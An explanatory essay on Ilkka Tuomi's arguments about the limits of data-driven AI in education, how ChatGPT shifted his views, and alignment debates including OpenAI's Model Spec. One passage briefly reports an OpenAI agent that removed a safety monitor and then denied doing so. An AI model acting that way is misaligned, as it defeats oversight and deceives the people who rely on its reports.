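# Ilkka Tuomi on the limits of data-driven and generative AI

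## Who is Ilkka Tuomi, and what kind of AI is he writing about?

Ilkka Tuomi is a Finnish researcher who writes about artificial intelligence (AI), learning and innovation. He leads Meaning Processing Ltd, a research company in Helsinki, and has written about AI in education for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science and knowledge service. His central claim is that AI systems trained on data learn more narrowly than people do. He concludes that schools should ask what education is for before asking how AI can make it more efficient.

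Tuomi studied theoretical physics and holds a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Helsinki. According to the "la Caixa" Foundation's profile *Ilkka Tuomi*, he spent more than ten years at the Nokia Research Center, where he was a principal scientist, and also worked at the JRC and as a visitor at the University of California, Berkeley. He has led Meaning Processing since 2005 and has advised the European Union on the ethics of AI.

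Tuomi's early research was on knowledge management, the study of how organisations create and share what their members know. He published *Corporate Knowledge* in 1999. In *Networks of Innovation* (2002) he turned to the internet and open-source software and proposed a theory of how innovation happens there. He uses "innovation" in an unusual sense, counting a new device as one only once people have built new social practices around it. He has also worked on foresight, the study of possible futures as a help to planning. The profile *Ilkka Tuomi* from STIAS, a research institute where he was a fellow, lists his chapter "Ontological Expansion". The title is his term for innovation or learning that creates things and concepts for which no earlier data can exist. He returns to that idea in his writing on AI, where he asks how much a system can learn about the future from records of the past.

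### His writings on AI and education

Five publications and one interview carry most of his argument. In order of date, they are:

- *Vygotsky Meets Backpropagation* (2018), a paper that Tuomi wrote alone for a conference on AI in education in London in June 2018. He compares learning in an image-recognition network with the way children form concepts.
- *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning, Teaching, and Education* (2018), a JRC report from November of that year. Tuomi is its only author, though three JRC staff edited it.
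- *Beyond Mastery* (2023), a commentary by Tuomi alone, which the *International Journal of Artificial Intelligence in Education* put online in June 2023.
- *On the Futures of Technology in Education* (2023), a second JRC report, from September 2023. Tuomi wrote it with Romina Cachia and Daniel Villar-Onrubia, so its claims belong to all three.
- An article from 2025.
- An interview from August 2025, which the "la Caixa" Foundation published as *Ilkka Tuomi* (2025) after he spoke at a summer school in Zaragoza.

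The JRC publishes such reports as scientific advice, and they do not express the Commission's policy. The two 2018 works predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Tuomi's latest known statements on the subject date from 2025, so none of his known statements covers what AI systems did in 2026.

His interest in AI is much older than this list. In the 2018 report he cites his 1988 paper on neural computing and a 1989 work with Sara Heinämaa on the philosophical foundations of AI. He told the "la Caixa" Foundation that the physics of living and complex systems first led him to neural networks, and that these led him to ask what knowledge, perception and memory are. He finds the French philosopher Henri Bergson especially useful on these questions. Bergson treated intelligence as a way for living beings to solve practical problems in their environment, whereas most earlier philosophers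 had treated it as the contemplation of abstract ideas.

### Knowledge-based and data-driven AI

Tuomi mainly criticises data-driven AI, whose behaviour depends on the examples in its training data rather than on rules that people write down. To build a data-driven program that teaches fractions, developers collect the answers of many thousands of pupils and train a network to predict which exercise or hint will help the next pupil. In knowledge-based AI, people put a model of the subject into the program by hand. For fractions, experts write down the rules for adding them, the usual mistakes and a suitable hint for each mistake. The program then compares a pupil's answer with these rules and picks the hint.

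In the 2018 report Tuomi called the second kind "data-based" and also described an older, logic-based kind. Its pioneers believed that thinking consists of manipulating statements by formal rules. In 1955 three of them wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. By the 1970s most researchers accepted that general rules of inference were not enough and began to add detailed knowledge of particular subjects. A typical system had an "inference engine", which drew conclusions, and a "knowledge base", which held what experts knew. MYCIN, for example, recommended antibiotics and doses based on a patient's symptoms. Two thirds of the Fortune 500 companies used such expert systems in the 1980s. Interest then fell, partly because specialists had to build another knowledge base for every new subject.

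Data-driven AI is the oldest of the three. In 1958 the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described a network that learned to recognise patterns, and Tuomi considers it in many ways identical to the image-recognition networks of 2018. The modern networks have many more layers and run on machines about a trillion times faster. They became practical around 2012 thanks to the combination of cheap graphics processors that could do many calculations at once, very large collections of digital text and images, and free software that reduced the programming to a few lines.

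Schools adopted data-driven AI later than other users. In *AI Education Perspective*, a November 2022 message to a mailing list on AI teaching, Tuomi pointed out that research on AI in education had only recently turned to data-driven AI, and that many influential and commercial systems were still knowledge-based. An objection to learning from data therefore does not automatically apply to the tutoring programs that schools have used longest. Tuomi's separate objections to those programs concern the aims of the teaching more than the technology.

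### How a neural network learns

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Each artificial "neuron" multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The weights determine what the network produces, and training adjusts them until the errors become small.

A single neuron with a single weight is enough to show the procedure. Suppose that the input is 2, the weight is 0.5 and the correct output is 3. The neuron produces 0.5 × 2 = 1. If we measure the error as the square of the difference, it is (1 − 3)² = 4. Calculus gives the slope of the error, that is, how fast the error changes as the weight changes. Here the slope is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that a larger weight would reduce the error. The training program therefore moves the weight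 a small step against the slope:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The neuron now produces 1.8 and the error falls from 4 to 1.44. The program repeats this with many examples.

A real network may have millions or billions of weights, and most of them affect the output only through later layers. To find the slope for an early weight, the program multiplies how much the weight changes its own neuron by how much that neuron changes the next one, and so on up to the error. If there are several routes to the output, it adds the results for each. The method is called backpropagation because the program starts from the error at the output and works back one layer at a time. Tuomi credits its first explicit description to Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki. The method became widely known only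 in the mid-1980s.

In 2018 most networks learned from examples that people had labelled, a method called supervised learning. Before a network could learn to tell cats from dogs, someone had to mark each training picture as a cat or a dog. Between 2007 and 2010, 48,940 people in 167 countries worked online to label ImageNet, a public collection of about 14 million pictures. A well-known competition used 1.2 million of these pictures and 1,000 types of object. By 2017 the best networks included the correct type among their five most likely guesses 97.7% of the time. Tuomi concluded from this kind of training that the supply of data was the main technical bottleneck for AI, and that much of the apparent intelligence of these systems came from the people who had supplied the categories.

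### How a large language model learns

Text makes much of that labelling unnecessary. A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and the document already contains the correct answer. Given the words "Helsinki is the capital of", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A standard measure of its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token. If it gave "Finland" a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.6. The training program then adjusts the network's weights by backpropagation to reduce the error, which falls to about 0.7 once the probability reaches 0.5. Developers repeat this over a vast quantity of text.

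To make better predictions, the network must use a lot of information about how words go together. In 2018, Tuomi described an earlier technique that showed how much of this information text contains. GloVe, a system from Stanford University, used up to 840 billion tokens of internet text to turn each of about two million words into a list of 300 numbers. These numbers work as coordinates, and the positions of words relative to one another reflect how people use them. Translation programs could use such coordinates without any rules of grammar. Tuomi found that this worked "surprisingly well in practice", although he thought that a purely statistical method could not comprehend new or creative uses of language.

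A model trained only to predict text is awkward to use. If a user types a question, the model may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore train it further to follow instructions. They first give it examples of requests with good answers. Then people mark which of several answers from the model they prefer, and the developers adjust the weights to make similar answers more likely. *Assistance Not Usurpation*, a paper on language models and human originality, calls this later stage reinforcement learning from human feedback.

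In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. It can learn this way without human examples. Google's AlphaZero, which Tuomi discusses in the 2018 report, started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go and learned by playing against itself. Developers of language models now use reinforcement learning in a similar way on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. So "data-driven" covers both systems that imitate existing examples and systems that produce much of their own training data, and the difference matters for claims about what training on data can achieve.

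### Skinner and Vygotsky

Tuomi judges all these methods against two theories of human learning. The first is the American psychologist B. F. Skinner's theory of operant conditioning, in which reward makes an action more frequent and punishment makes it less frequent. A pigeon that gets grain for pecking a disc will peck it more often, and a trainer can build up complicated behaviour by rewarding small steps towards it. Skinner wanted schools to apply the same principle through teaching machines, which took pupils through a subject in short steps with immediate feedback. Tuomi recounts in *Beyond Mastery* that there were hundreds of instructional programmes by 1964, but Skinner complained that people mostly used the technology for testing, not teaching. Tuomi argues that data-driven AI has revived operant conditioning on a global scale. The comparison fits reinforcement learning best. It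 is looser for supervised learning and text prediction, because there the training program has the correct answer, not only a reward, and can calculate which way to move every weight.

The second theory comes from Lev Vygotsky (1896–1934), a Soviet psychologist who studied how children come to think with concepts. Vygotsky held that a child's thinking develops through contact with other people and through what a culture has already made. *A Review of Flipped Classroom and Cooperative Learning Method* lists writing, language and numbers among the cultural signs that children learn to use with the help of peers and teachers. Vygotsky called what a child can do with help, but not yet alone, the zone of proximal development. The child gradually learns to do in her own head what she first did with others. For example, a small child may use "uncle" correctly for one man. Later, with an adult's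 help, she learns that an uncle is a parent's brother, and how the word relates to "aunt", "cousin" and "nephew". She can then work out how people she has never met are related, and see that her own father may be somebody's uncle. For Tuomi, this kind of learning matters most in education because it enables the child to think and act in ways she couldn't before.

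## Why does he say that machine learning falls short of human understanding?

Tuomi has made this case in parts since 1999. He argues that data-driven AI learns by association and reward, as an animal does, so it works at the level of routine and cannot represent why anyone does anything. He also argues that its training data leave out most of the unspoken knowledge that gives them meaning. Finally, he says, people can learn to see the world through new concepts, whereas the data record only what people have already produced. Any of these claims could be wrong without the others being wrong, and the one about learning by association and reward is the weakest.

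### Conditioning and "mechanical instincts"

In *Beyond Mastery*, Tuomi writes that the global computer network learns like an insect. He takes the comparison from Bergson, who contrasted instinct, a ready-made way of acting, with intellect, which makes new tools. Tuomi thinks the systems of Google and Meta have instincts but no intellect, and he writes, "With a trillion pigeons, you can make a large language model." In the 2018 report he had already suggested "mechanical instincts" as a better name for most AI at the time. A network that learns from labelled pictures connects a pattern with a response, which very simple animals can also do. Human learners also need to know what counts as knowledge, how to get more of it, how to direct their own attention and why they are learning. Tuomi agreed with the education researcher Rosemary Luckin that AI lacked most of these abilities.

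Tuomi's account of how machines learn is not always accurate. Tuomi (2020), in *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in education*, a briefing for the European Parliament, traced the AI boom to a "simple associative learning rule" that strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. Psychologists call this Hebbian learning, but networks trained by backpropagation learn differently. For example, if a neuron has an input of 2, a weight of 0.5 and an output of 1, a Hebbian rule with a step size of 0.05 raises the weight to 0.6 because both sides are active. Backpropagation with the same step size compares the output with the correct answer, so the weight rises to 0.9 if that answer is 3 and falls to 0.3 if it is 0. Training therefore adjusts the weights toward a calculation that gives the right answers, rather than just recording which things occur together, and in a network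 with many layers that calculation can be complicated.

Even when a system learns from reward alone, the reward explains how the system changes, not what it can come to represent. Natural selection also works by trial and success, and it produced the human brain. A pigeon will not learn algebra however much grain it gets as a reward, but that limit comes from the pigeon rather than from learning by reward.

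An experiment with the board game Othello gives more direct evidence. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, written only as the names of squares. The model learned to predict legal moves without being given the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network to work out from the model's internal activity which squares were empty and which held a black or white disc, and it made few mistakes. When they altered that activity to match a different position, the model mostly predicted moves that were legal in the new position. It had evidently built something like a board because a board helps with prediction. The experiment shows that a simple training method does not necessarily produce a simple model. Because Othello has only 64 squares and fixed rules, it does not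 show how well a model can represent a town or a friendship.

### Why, what and how

Tuomi's next claim depends less on how the training works and comes from the Soviet psychologist Aleksei Leont'ev, a colleague of Vygotsky, who divided human action into three levels. An *activity* is why a person acts, and its motive makes sense within a society. An *act* is what the person does to reach a definite goal. An *operation* is how the person carries out the act with the tools at hand. In the 2018 report, Tuomi applies this to teaching. Teaching is an activity whose motive is that children become citizens, fulfil their potential and find good jobs. Writing material for a class is an act, and inserting a picture on a slide while writing it is an operation.

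Essay grading, which Tuomi listed in 2020 among the existing uses of AI in education, shows what the levels mean for a machine. Suppose a school trains a network on 10,000 essays that teachers have marked from 1 to 6. The network produces a number for each essay, and the training program adjusts the weights until these numbers are close to the teachers' marks. In an interview with the "la Caixa" Foundation, Tuomi said that one reason to set essays is that students learn to think and to structure ideas by writing them. The teacher's work and the network's compare as follows.

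| Level | The teacher | The network |
|---|---|---|
| Activity (why) | Helps students learn to think and find a voice of their own | Has nothing that corresponds to this |
| Act (what) | Judges whether the argument holds and what this student should work on next | Does not do this |
| Operation (how) | Applies the scale and writes down a 4 | Turns the text into a number close to 4 |

The difference shows when a student does something unusual, such as answering a question about the causes of a war with a letter from a soldier. The teacher sees that her grading scale does not fit the answer, and she stops to ask what the task was for. Tuomi cites the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède's principle that people become aware of a routine, and start to think, when it meets an obstacle. The network scores the letter like any other text. If past teachers rewarded conventional essays, the score will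 probably be low. Tuomi concluded in 2018 that such assessment necessarily repeats old measures of success.

He placed neural networks on the lowest level, but put logic-based and knowledge-based systems on the middle level because they solve problems with explicit concepts. He thought no AI had reached the level of activity. In 2023 Tuomi went further and wrote that data-driven AI "has no way to represent the 'why'", or what Aristotle called final causes, the purposes for which things happen. For the same reason, he considers it futile to look for ethical AI in the algorithms alone, apart from the social practice in which people use them.

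This describes the essay-marking network well, but it doesn't fit a large language model. A teacher can tell such a model that she set the essay to encourage students to take risks. The model can then mark the soldier's letter with that in mind, explain the mark and point out that the usual scale doesn't suit the letter. The model represents the purpose at least as well as a written plan does. By Tuomi's own criteria, it belongs on the middle level, where he put older programs that could do much less.

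The essay example supports a narrower claim, that the model has no purpose of its own. The teacher supplies the purpose, and nothing is at stake for the model in whether the student learns to write. AlphaZero likewise plays to win, but it never decided that winning mattered. Tuomi's remark about the "why" conflates having a purpose with representing one, and the example does not show that the model fails to represent one.

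Tuomi also argues that nobody can build activity from the bottom up. He compares it with language, where we cannot find the meaning of an utterance by adding up the definitions of its words, because the sense of each word depends on the whole. This is a good reason not to explain teaching as a series of mouse clicks, but a weaker reason to think that a system made of simple parts will never work at a higher level. People understand sentences even though their individual neurons do not. Language models learn from fragments of words, yet they use the whole sentence to interpret each word.

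### Meaning and unspoken knowledge

In *Beyond Mastery*, Tuomi points out that the number two may mean very different things to a child and a mathematics professor. The child may think of two fingers. The professor may think of an integer or a set, and can connect it with whole branches of algebra. (Tuomi adds "an initial object in a category of rings", but that describes the system of all integers, not the number two.) A test that asks only for 1 + 1 does not reveal the difference, because both give the same answer. For Tuomi, knowing something means being able to use it within a practice, and practices differ.

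People engaged in a practice know much that they cannot put into words, which the Hungarian-British thinker Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. We can make sense of what we attend to only against a background that we do not attend to. In the 2018 report, Tuomi gives the example of a pianist playing Bach's Goldberg Variations. Playing one note takes less than a second, so it seems to fit the AI researcher Andrew Ng's rule of thumb that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person under a second. But the pianist needed years of practice to play that note well, and to interpret the piece she has to know how Bach relates to other composers and how earlier performers played him. A machine could produce a similar sound without any of this. Tuomi therefore argues that the real obstacle to automation is the difference between observable behaviour and its meaning. Once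 people have fixed the meaning, a machine may well learn the behaviour from examples.

He had made a related point about data in *Data Is More than Knowledge* (1999). Textbooks on knowledge management usually started with data, or raw facts, which people organise into information and turn into knowledge by understanding it in context. Tuomi reversed this order, arguing that somebody must already know a good deal before anything can count as data. A "2" in a school database could be a mark, a number of siblings or a number of days absent. It is a datum only because someone decided what to record, in what units and for what purpose. The 10,000 marked essays also depend on earlier decisions, for example that an essay is the work of one person and that a single number can express its quality. The network receives the results of these decisions without the discussions behind them.

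The argument about data seems right to me as a warning against treating a data set as a neutral record. The argument about tacit knowledge is harder to use against data-driven AI.

Knowledge that people cannot put into words caused the most trouble for knowledge-based AI, which relied on experts to state the rules they followed. Neural networks do not need anyone to state the rules. Nobody can say exactly how they recognise a cat, but networks learned to do it from pictures.

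The philosopher Holger Lyre gives a more general reply in *Understanding AI* (2024). Lyre asks whether language models have semantic grounding, meaning whatever ties words to what they are about. He treats it as a matter of degree and divides it into three kinds:

- *Functional grounding* is the ability to use a word correctly in reasoning and in tasks. A model that can count two apples, prove that two is prime and define it as a set has a good deal of this.
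- *Social grounding* comes from sharing the usage of a language community. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but they still mean elms when they say "elm", because others can tell the trees apart.
- *Causal grounding* is a connection with the things themselves. A language model's connection is mostly indirect and runs through people who saw elms and wrote about them.

Lyre finds at least basic evidence of all three in language models, and he sees a strong argument in signs that they build internal models of the world. He concludes that they understand language in an elementary sense.

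Tuomi and Lyre differ mainly on whether a system must take part in a practice to grasp its meanings, or can inherit them from people who do. People must inherit some meanings, since most learned what "Jupiter" or "inflation" means largely from other people's words. But they had already learned many other words by handling things and dealing with others. Lyre's argument therefore weakens the view that language models have no access to meaning, though it leaves open how much the models miss by not taking part in the practice.

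### Concepts for which no data exist yet

Vygotsky gave people nonsense words to study how they form new concepts. In *Thinking and Speech* he describes an earlier experiment of this kind, in which "fal" came to mean things that are small and light. Because the word was new to everyone, adults had no advantage over children. Towsey, in *Wolves in Sheep's Clothing*, describes a version with 22 wooden blocks that differ in colour, shape, height and width. Each has a nonsense word on its underside. The experimenter turns over a block marked "mur" and asks which others belong with it. A young child may pick blocks that seem to go together. An older one may match one block by colour and the next by shape. Children learn only later that "mur" means tall and narrow, whatever the colour or shape.

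Vygotsky noticed that a child could choose exactly the right blocks without having the concept. He called this a pseudoconcept. It gives Tuomi a good reason not to take a network's correct labels as proof of understanding. Tuomi ran an experiment on Google's Inception-v3 network for his 2018 conference paper. In it, he found important limitations in the popular algorithms of the time, but he also used Vygotsky's theory to suggest better designs, so he was not arguing there that no machine could ever form concepts.

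Tuomi argues that important learning changes a person's ontology, the stock of things and concepts with which they understand the world, and that important innovation changes the world as well. He calls this ontological expansion, and it goes beyond sorting blocks. In 1850 there were no data on telephone calls, because there were no telephones and nobody was in the habit of calling friends. A network trained on records from that year could have learned a lot about letters but nothing about telephone calls. Tuomi concludes that people must learn such new realities by exploring, and cannot arrive at them by adding to existing knowledge.

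People in 1850 had no data about telephone calls either. People developed the telephone by building devices, trying them out and finding uses for them. The argument therefore applies more strongly to systems that learn only from old records than to systems that can act and learn from the results. AlphaZero, for example, learned from games it played against itself, although within rules that people had fixed.

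In the 2018 report, Tuomi accepted that machines might innovate to the extent that innovation means combining existing pieces of knowledge. He doubted that this was enough to simulate living or social systems, partly because of work by the American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. Rosen argued that an organism's functions produce and maintain one another in a way that no computer program can fully reproduce. Other researchers dispute his proof. Even if it holds, a machine may not need to reproduce an organism in full to form a new concept.

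### A test from mathematics

In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about the multiplication of square matrices, which are tables of numbers with as many rows as columns. The school method takes about n³ operations for two n-by-n matrices, because each of the n² entries in the answer needs about n multiplications. Mathematicians had long looked for the smallest possible exponent. Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) that they had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and that many expected the smallest to be 2. The AI proved that it is exactly 9/4. For very large matrices, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method.

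No mathematician had found this answer, so the AI cannot have copied it from human work. This refutes the strong version of Tuomi's claim, that systems trained on data can only repeat the past. It also counts against placing data-driven AI at the level of routine, because finding such a proof means solving a problem, and Tuomi assigns problem-solving to the middle level. Ng's one-second rule no longer describes what such systems can do.

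Tuomi has a reply on ontological expansion in *Beyond Mastery*, where he calls mathematics a "very extraordinary" way of knowing. Its truths do not depend on experiments with nature, its concepts normally change gradually, and programmers can easily translate its formal rules into code. The matrix problem fits this description. People had already defined matrices and the exponent, asked the question and agreed on what would count as a proof, so the AI could find new knowledge without changing what the question meant.

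This reply raises difficulties, however. Tuomi was explaining why tutoring programs do well in elementary mathematics, where a student works through known steps, whereas research requires finding steps that nobody knows. Mathematics has also gained new concepts over time, from negative numbers to the abstract algebra in Tuomi's example of the professor, so he cannot treat it as a closed world. And if he calls the proof a mere combination of existing ideas, he needs a way to tell such combinations from human discoveries, which also build on earlier work.

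A harder test would be whether an AI system introduced a concept that mathematicians then used to ask questions they could not have asked before. Tuomi counts something as an innovation only when people build new practices around it, so whether a proof qualifies would depend on what mathematicians did with the idea over the following years.

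## How did ChatGPT change his assessment?

ChatGPT changed Tuomi's view of what data-driven AI can do much more than his view of how it learns. The change is clearest in *On the Futures of Technology in Education*, a September 2023 JRC report he wrote with Romina Cachia and Daniel Villar-Onrubia. The three credited language models with abilities that his earlier arguments gave no reason to expect.

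### Abilities that nobody had built in

Tuomi and colleagues noted that generative models had regularly surprised their developers. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E could draw "a tapir made of accordion", which combines two things that rarely appear together. It could also draw "a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog", which requires keeping track of which animal wears the sweater and which is on the lead. This was surprising because developers had trained the underlying language models only to predict the next word, without building in any mechanism for abstraction or forming concepts.

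Tuomi and colleagues were cautious. They wrote that DALL-E "apparently" had these abilities, and they cited other researchers who saw "sparks of general intelligence" in GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. But they thought that theories of learning would have to take such abilities seriously.

In a footnote to the same report, Tuomi and colleagues made what may be the larger concession. They concluded that large language models erode the distinction between knowledge-based and data-driven AI, because a large language model forms its own model of a subject during training and developers can then use it as an "expert" reasoner. When a pupil writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, for example, an older program recognises the mistake only if someone has listed it. A language model can work out that the pupil added the numerators and denominators separately, although nobody entered that rule.

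They also revised what Tuomi had said about data. In 2018 he saw the supply of data as the main technical bottleneck, but language models can get around it by using text people have already put on the internet. Users can also give a model new information in the prompt, the text it responds to, so it can adapt to things that were unknown when its developers trained it. This somewhat weakens his argument about concepts for which no data exist yet. For example, a model trained only on records from 1850 could not have foreseen the telephone, but it could have used a description of one in its prompt.

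### Is this consistent with *Beyond Mastery*?

Only three months earlier, in *Beyond Mastery*, Tuomi had written about a trillion pigeons and placed data-driven AI "solidly on the bottom operational level". The September report is much less dismissive, but it agrees with *Beyond Mastery* on how the systems learn. It still describes the learning process as purely behaviouristic and repeats the older label "artificial instincts".

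They disagree about the level at which the systems work. If a language model can serve as an expert reasoner, it no longer belongs below the knowledge-based programs that Tuomi put on the middle level. Tuomi could answer that the concepts in a language model are not explicit, since nobody can simply read them off the weights. But being harder to inspect doesn't make the model's work more routine.

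The two texts also seem to conflict on whether AI can deal with reasons. In June, Tuomi wrote that data-driven AI cannot represent the "why". In September, Tuomi and colleagues wrote of language models that "they can explain what they are doing and why". Their example is a puzzle about a coin that starts heads up. They showed GPT-3.5 a worked answer in which two people each turn the coin over, and it is still heads up because two is an even number. They then asked about one person who turns it over twice, and the model gave the same steps and the right answer.

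The example is weak evidence that a model can report its reasons, because the model could have copied the worked answer with a few changes. Tuomi and his co-authors warned that such explanations may be false. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions a serious example of this from October 2026, in which one of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps) removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

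The coin puzzle is about the reason for a step, while *Beyond Mastery* is about the purpose of a whole activity, so the two statements are compatible if Tuomi meant in June only that the model has no purpose of its own.

Perhaps the more important change is in the question Tuomi asks. Building on Vygotsky, he and his colleagues suggest that language models may matter less for their own intelligence than for how they transform human intelligence. It then becomes less urgent to ask whether the model understands an essay than to ask what the student can think with the model's help.

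### Errors and tools

The authors were just as direct about the weaknesses of the 2023 models, which wrote convincing text that was factually wrong. The models had been poor at mathematics, although this had recently improved. They lacked access to recent news and could not track the passage of time. They also had trouble with languages little used on the internet. For example, researchers at the University of Turku had built a Finnish model with 13 billion weights and were already starting to run out of Finnish text.

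Tuomi and colleagues expected developers to deal with many of these weaknesses by connecting the models to other programs, such as search engines, calculators and calendars. Suppose that someone asks how many passengers fit in 23 buses with 47 seats each. With a calculator attached, the system works as follows:

1. The developer's program gives the model the question and a description of the tools it can use.
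2. The model predicts text as usual, but this text is a request to calculate 23 × 47.
3. The program recognises the request, pauses the model and runs the calculator.
4. The program adds the result, 1,081, to the text in front of the model, which then continues with its answer.

The model's weights do not change during any of this. It only needs to learn when to call a tool and how to write the request. Timo Schick and colleagues found a way to teach this in *Toolformer* (2023), which the JRC report uses as its example. They had a model insert possible requests into ordinary text, carried them out and kept those whose results made the next words easier to predict. For instance, if a calculator's result raises the probability the model gives "1,081" from 0.05 to 0.9, the model's error falls from about 3.0 to about 0.1, so they would keep the request. They then trained the model further on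 the text with the useful requests included.

Tools fix some weaknesses better than others. A calendar supplies the date and a search engine supplies today's news. By late 2026 mathematics was no longer a weakness, as the proof about matrix multiplication shows. Invented facts, or hallucinations, are harder to fix. Tuomi and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of 41% for GPT-3, an older model, on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the supplied text. Finding the right page with a search engine is therefore not enough, because the model may still add things that are not on it.

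### Whose values?

Tuomi and colleagues describe alignment as the problem of filtering out unacceptable outputs. The usual meaning is broader and also covers what an AI agent does. Their main point, which holds for both meanings, is that alignment in practice means alignment with "developer and evaluator preferences", because the training relies on people's judgments. They argue that any technical definition must eventually rest on an ethical and political theory of how people express their values and how a society combines them.

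An example shows why more data cannot replace such a theory. A pupil asks a chatbot for help with an essay. The chatbot can reply with an outline, a sample paragraph or a question that makes the pupil think, and three evaluators rank these replies.

| Evaluator | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Outline | Question | Sample paragraph |
| Teacher | Question | Sample paragraph | Outline |
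| Pupil | Sample paragraph | Outline | Question |

Two of the three prefer the outline to the question, two prefer the question to the paragraph, and two prefer the paragraph to the outline. Developers commonly train a model by giving each reply a single score, but no set of scores can match all three majorities. The French philosopher Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. Someone has to make the non-technical decision of whose ranking counts for more.

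In 2023, the AI company Anthropic trained its model Claude to revise its answers according to a "constitution" of 16 principles, using an AI system instead of human evaluators. Tuomi and colleagues objected that written principles do not remove the difficulty, because people interpret them in incompatible ways. A rule against discrimination, for example, might lead one teacher to leave a racist speech out of a history lesson and another to insist on discussing it.

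Tuomi had proposed a different starting point in January of that year, in *A Framework for Socio-Developmental Ethics in Educational AI* (Tuomi, 2023). He complained that ethical guidelines for AI rely on concepts such as privacy, fairness and transparency mainly because other guidelines use them too, and he found no shared theory behind them. His framework has three themes (agency, social fairness and justified choice), which he connects with theories of education and human development.

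Many guidelines require a "human in the loop", someone who can check and overrule the system. In the JRC report, Tuomi and colleagues point out that a person's ability to do this depends on what they have learned. A nine-year-old with a button for rejecting a tutoring program's advice does not control the program if she cannot tell when the advice is wrong. The same is true of an adult who approves a contract she cannot understand. This seems to be the most useful idea in Tuomi's ethics, because it gives a reason to ask what the human in the loop knows, as well as whether there is one.

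It also helps explain why *Beyond Mastery* claims that it is futile to look for ethical AI inside the algorithm. The same essay-marking network can be used to show a student which paragraph is weak or to decide who gets into university. These uses raise different ethical questions even though the network's weights are identical.

### A reply from OpenAI

OpenAI accepts much of this. Its Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company writes that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics, and that often there is no answer everyone can agree on. It responds with a procedure more than a theory. It publishes the rules so that people can criticise them, and a "chain of command" determines which instructions take priority. For instance, no user can override the rule against helping to build a bomb, but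 a user who wants the model to make fun of him can override the default against abuse.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The passage on agency is very close to Tuomi's views. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning against models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that he could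 regret it, but he decides whether to send it.

The remaining disagreement is about who decides. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the limits within which developers and users can give instructions. It asks the public where they disagree with it, as Constantin reports, but the public has no vote. So this is still alignment with a developer's preferences, though anyone can read and dispute them. Mowshowitz adds that the five values often conflict and that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help with hard cases. Tuomi and his co-authors had much the same worry about Claude's principles.

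Even so, "futile" is too strong. Training affects whether a chatbot writes a pupil's essay or asks her a question about it. An agent that removes a safety monitor and lies about it would be dangerous in any school, even one with sensible teachers. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and the only way to find and correct such faults is to examine the models and their training. Tuomi is right that examining them cannot settle what a school should use them for.

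OpenAI also answers his point about purposes. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own, because training them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean judging morality for everyone. The limit Tuomi sees in AI is therefore partly the developer's choice in this case.

### The forecasts, three years later

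Tuomi and his co-authors were sceptical about some of the excitement of 2023. They expected it to fade as people learned the limits of language models, and they thought developers would then increasingly combine these models with knowledge-based AI.

Judging by capital spending, the excitement has not receded. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026) that the four companies' spending would rise from about $410 billion in 2025 to $725 billion in 2026. Technology shares fell sharply in November 2026, but according to Reuters in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), investors were worried about financing, returns and obstacles to building data centres, not whether the models were capable.

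The forecast about hybrid systems was more accurate. Tuomi and colleagues gave the example of Khanmigo, a tutor based on GPT-4 whose design drew on an older knowledge-based program called AutoTutor. Mathematics now offers a more striking case, since Maier reports that the exponent in OpenAI's matrix proof has been formalised in Lean, a program that checks proofs by fixed logical rules. A data-driven system finds the argument, and a descendant of the oldest, logic-based kind of AI checks it. However, developers use such combinations because more capable models produce more work that needs checking, not because they were disappointed with language models.

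Tuomi and his co-authors also doubted that prompt writing would become a lasting expertise, since the models kept changing. They seem to have been right about prompting tricks. In 2023, users got better answers by telling a model to think step by step. OpenAI once included similar advice for difficult calculations in its Spec, but says its models now learn this through reinforcement learning. The wording of a request still matters when a user wants something unusual. According to Newsroom America, a user who wants a one-sided view should ask for it, because the model should not guess that he wants one. This requires a clear idea of what one wants more than special knowledge of the model.

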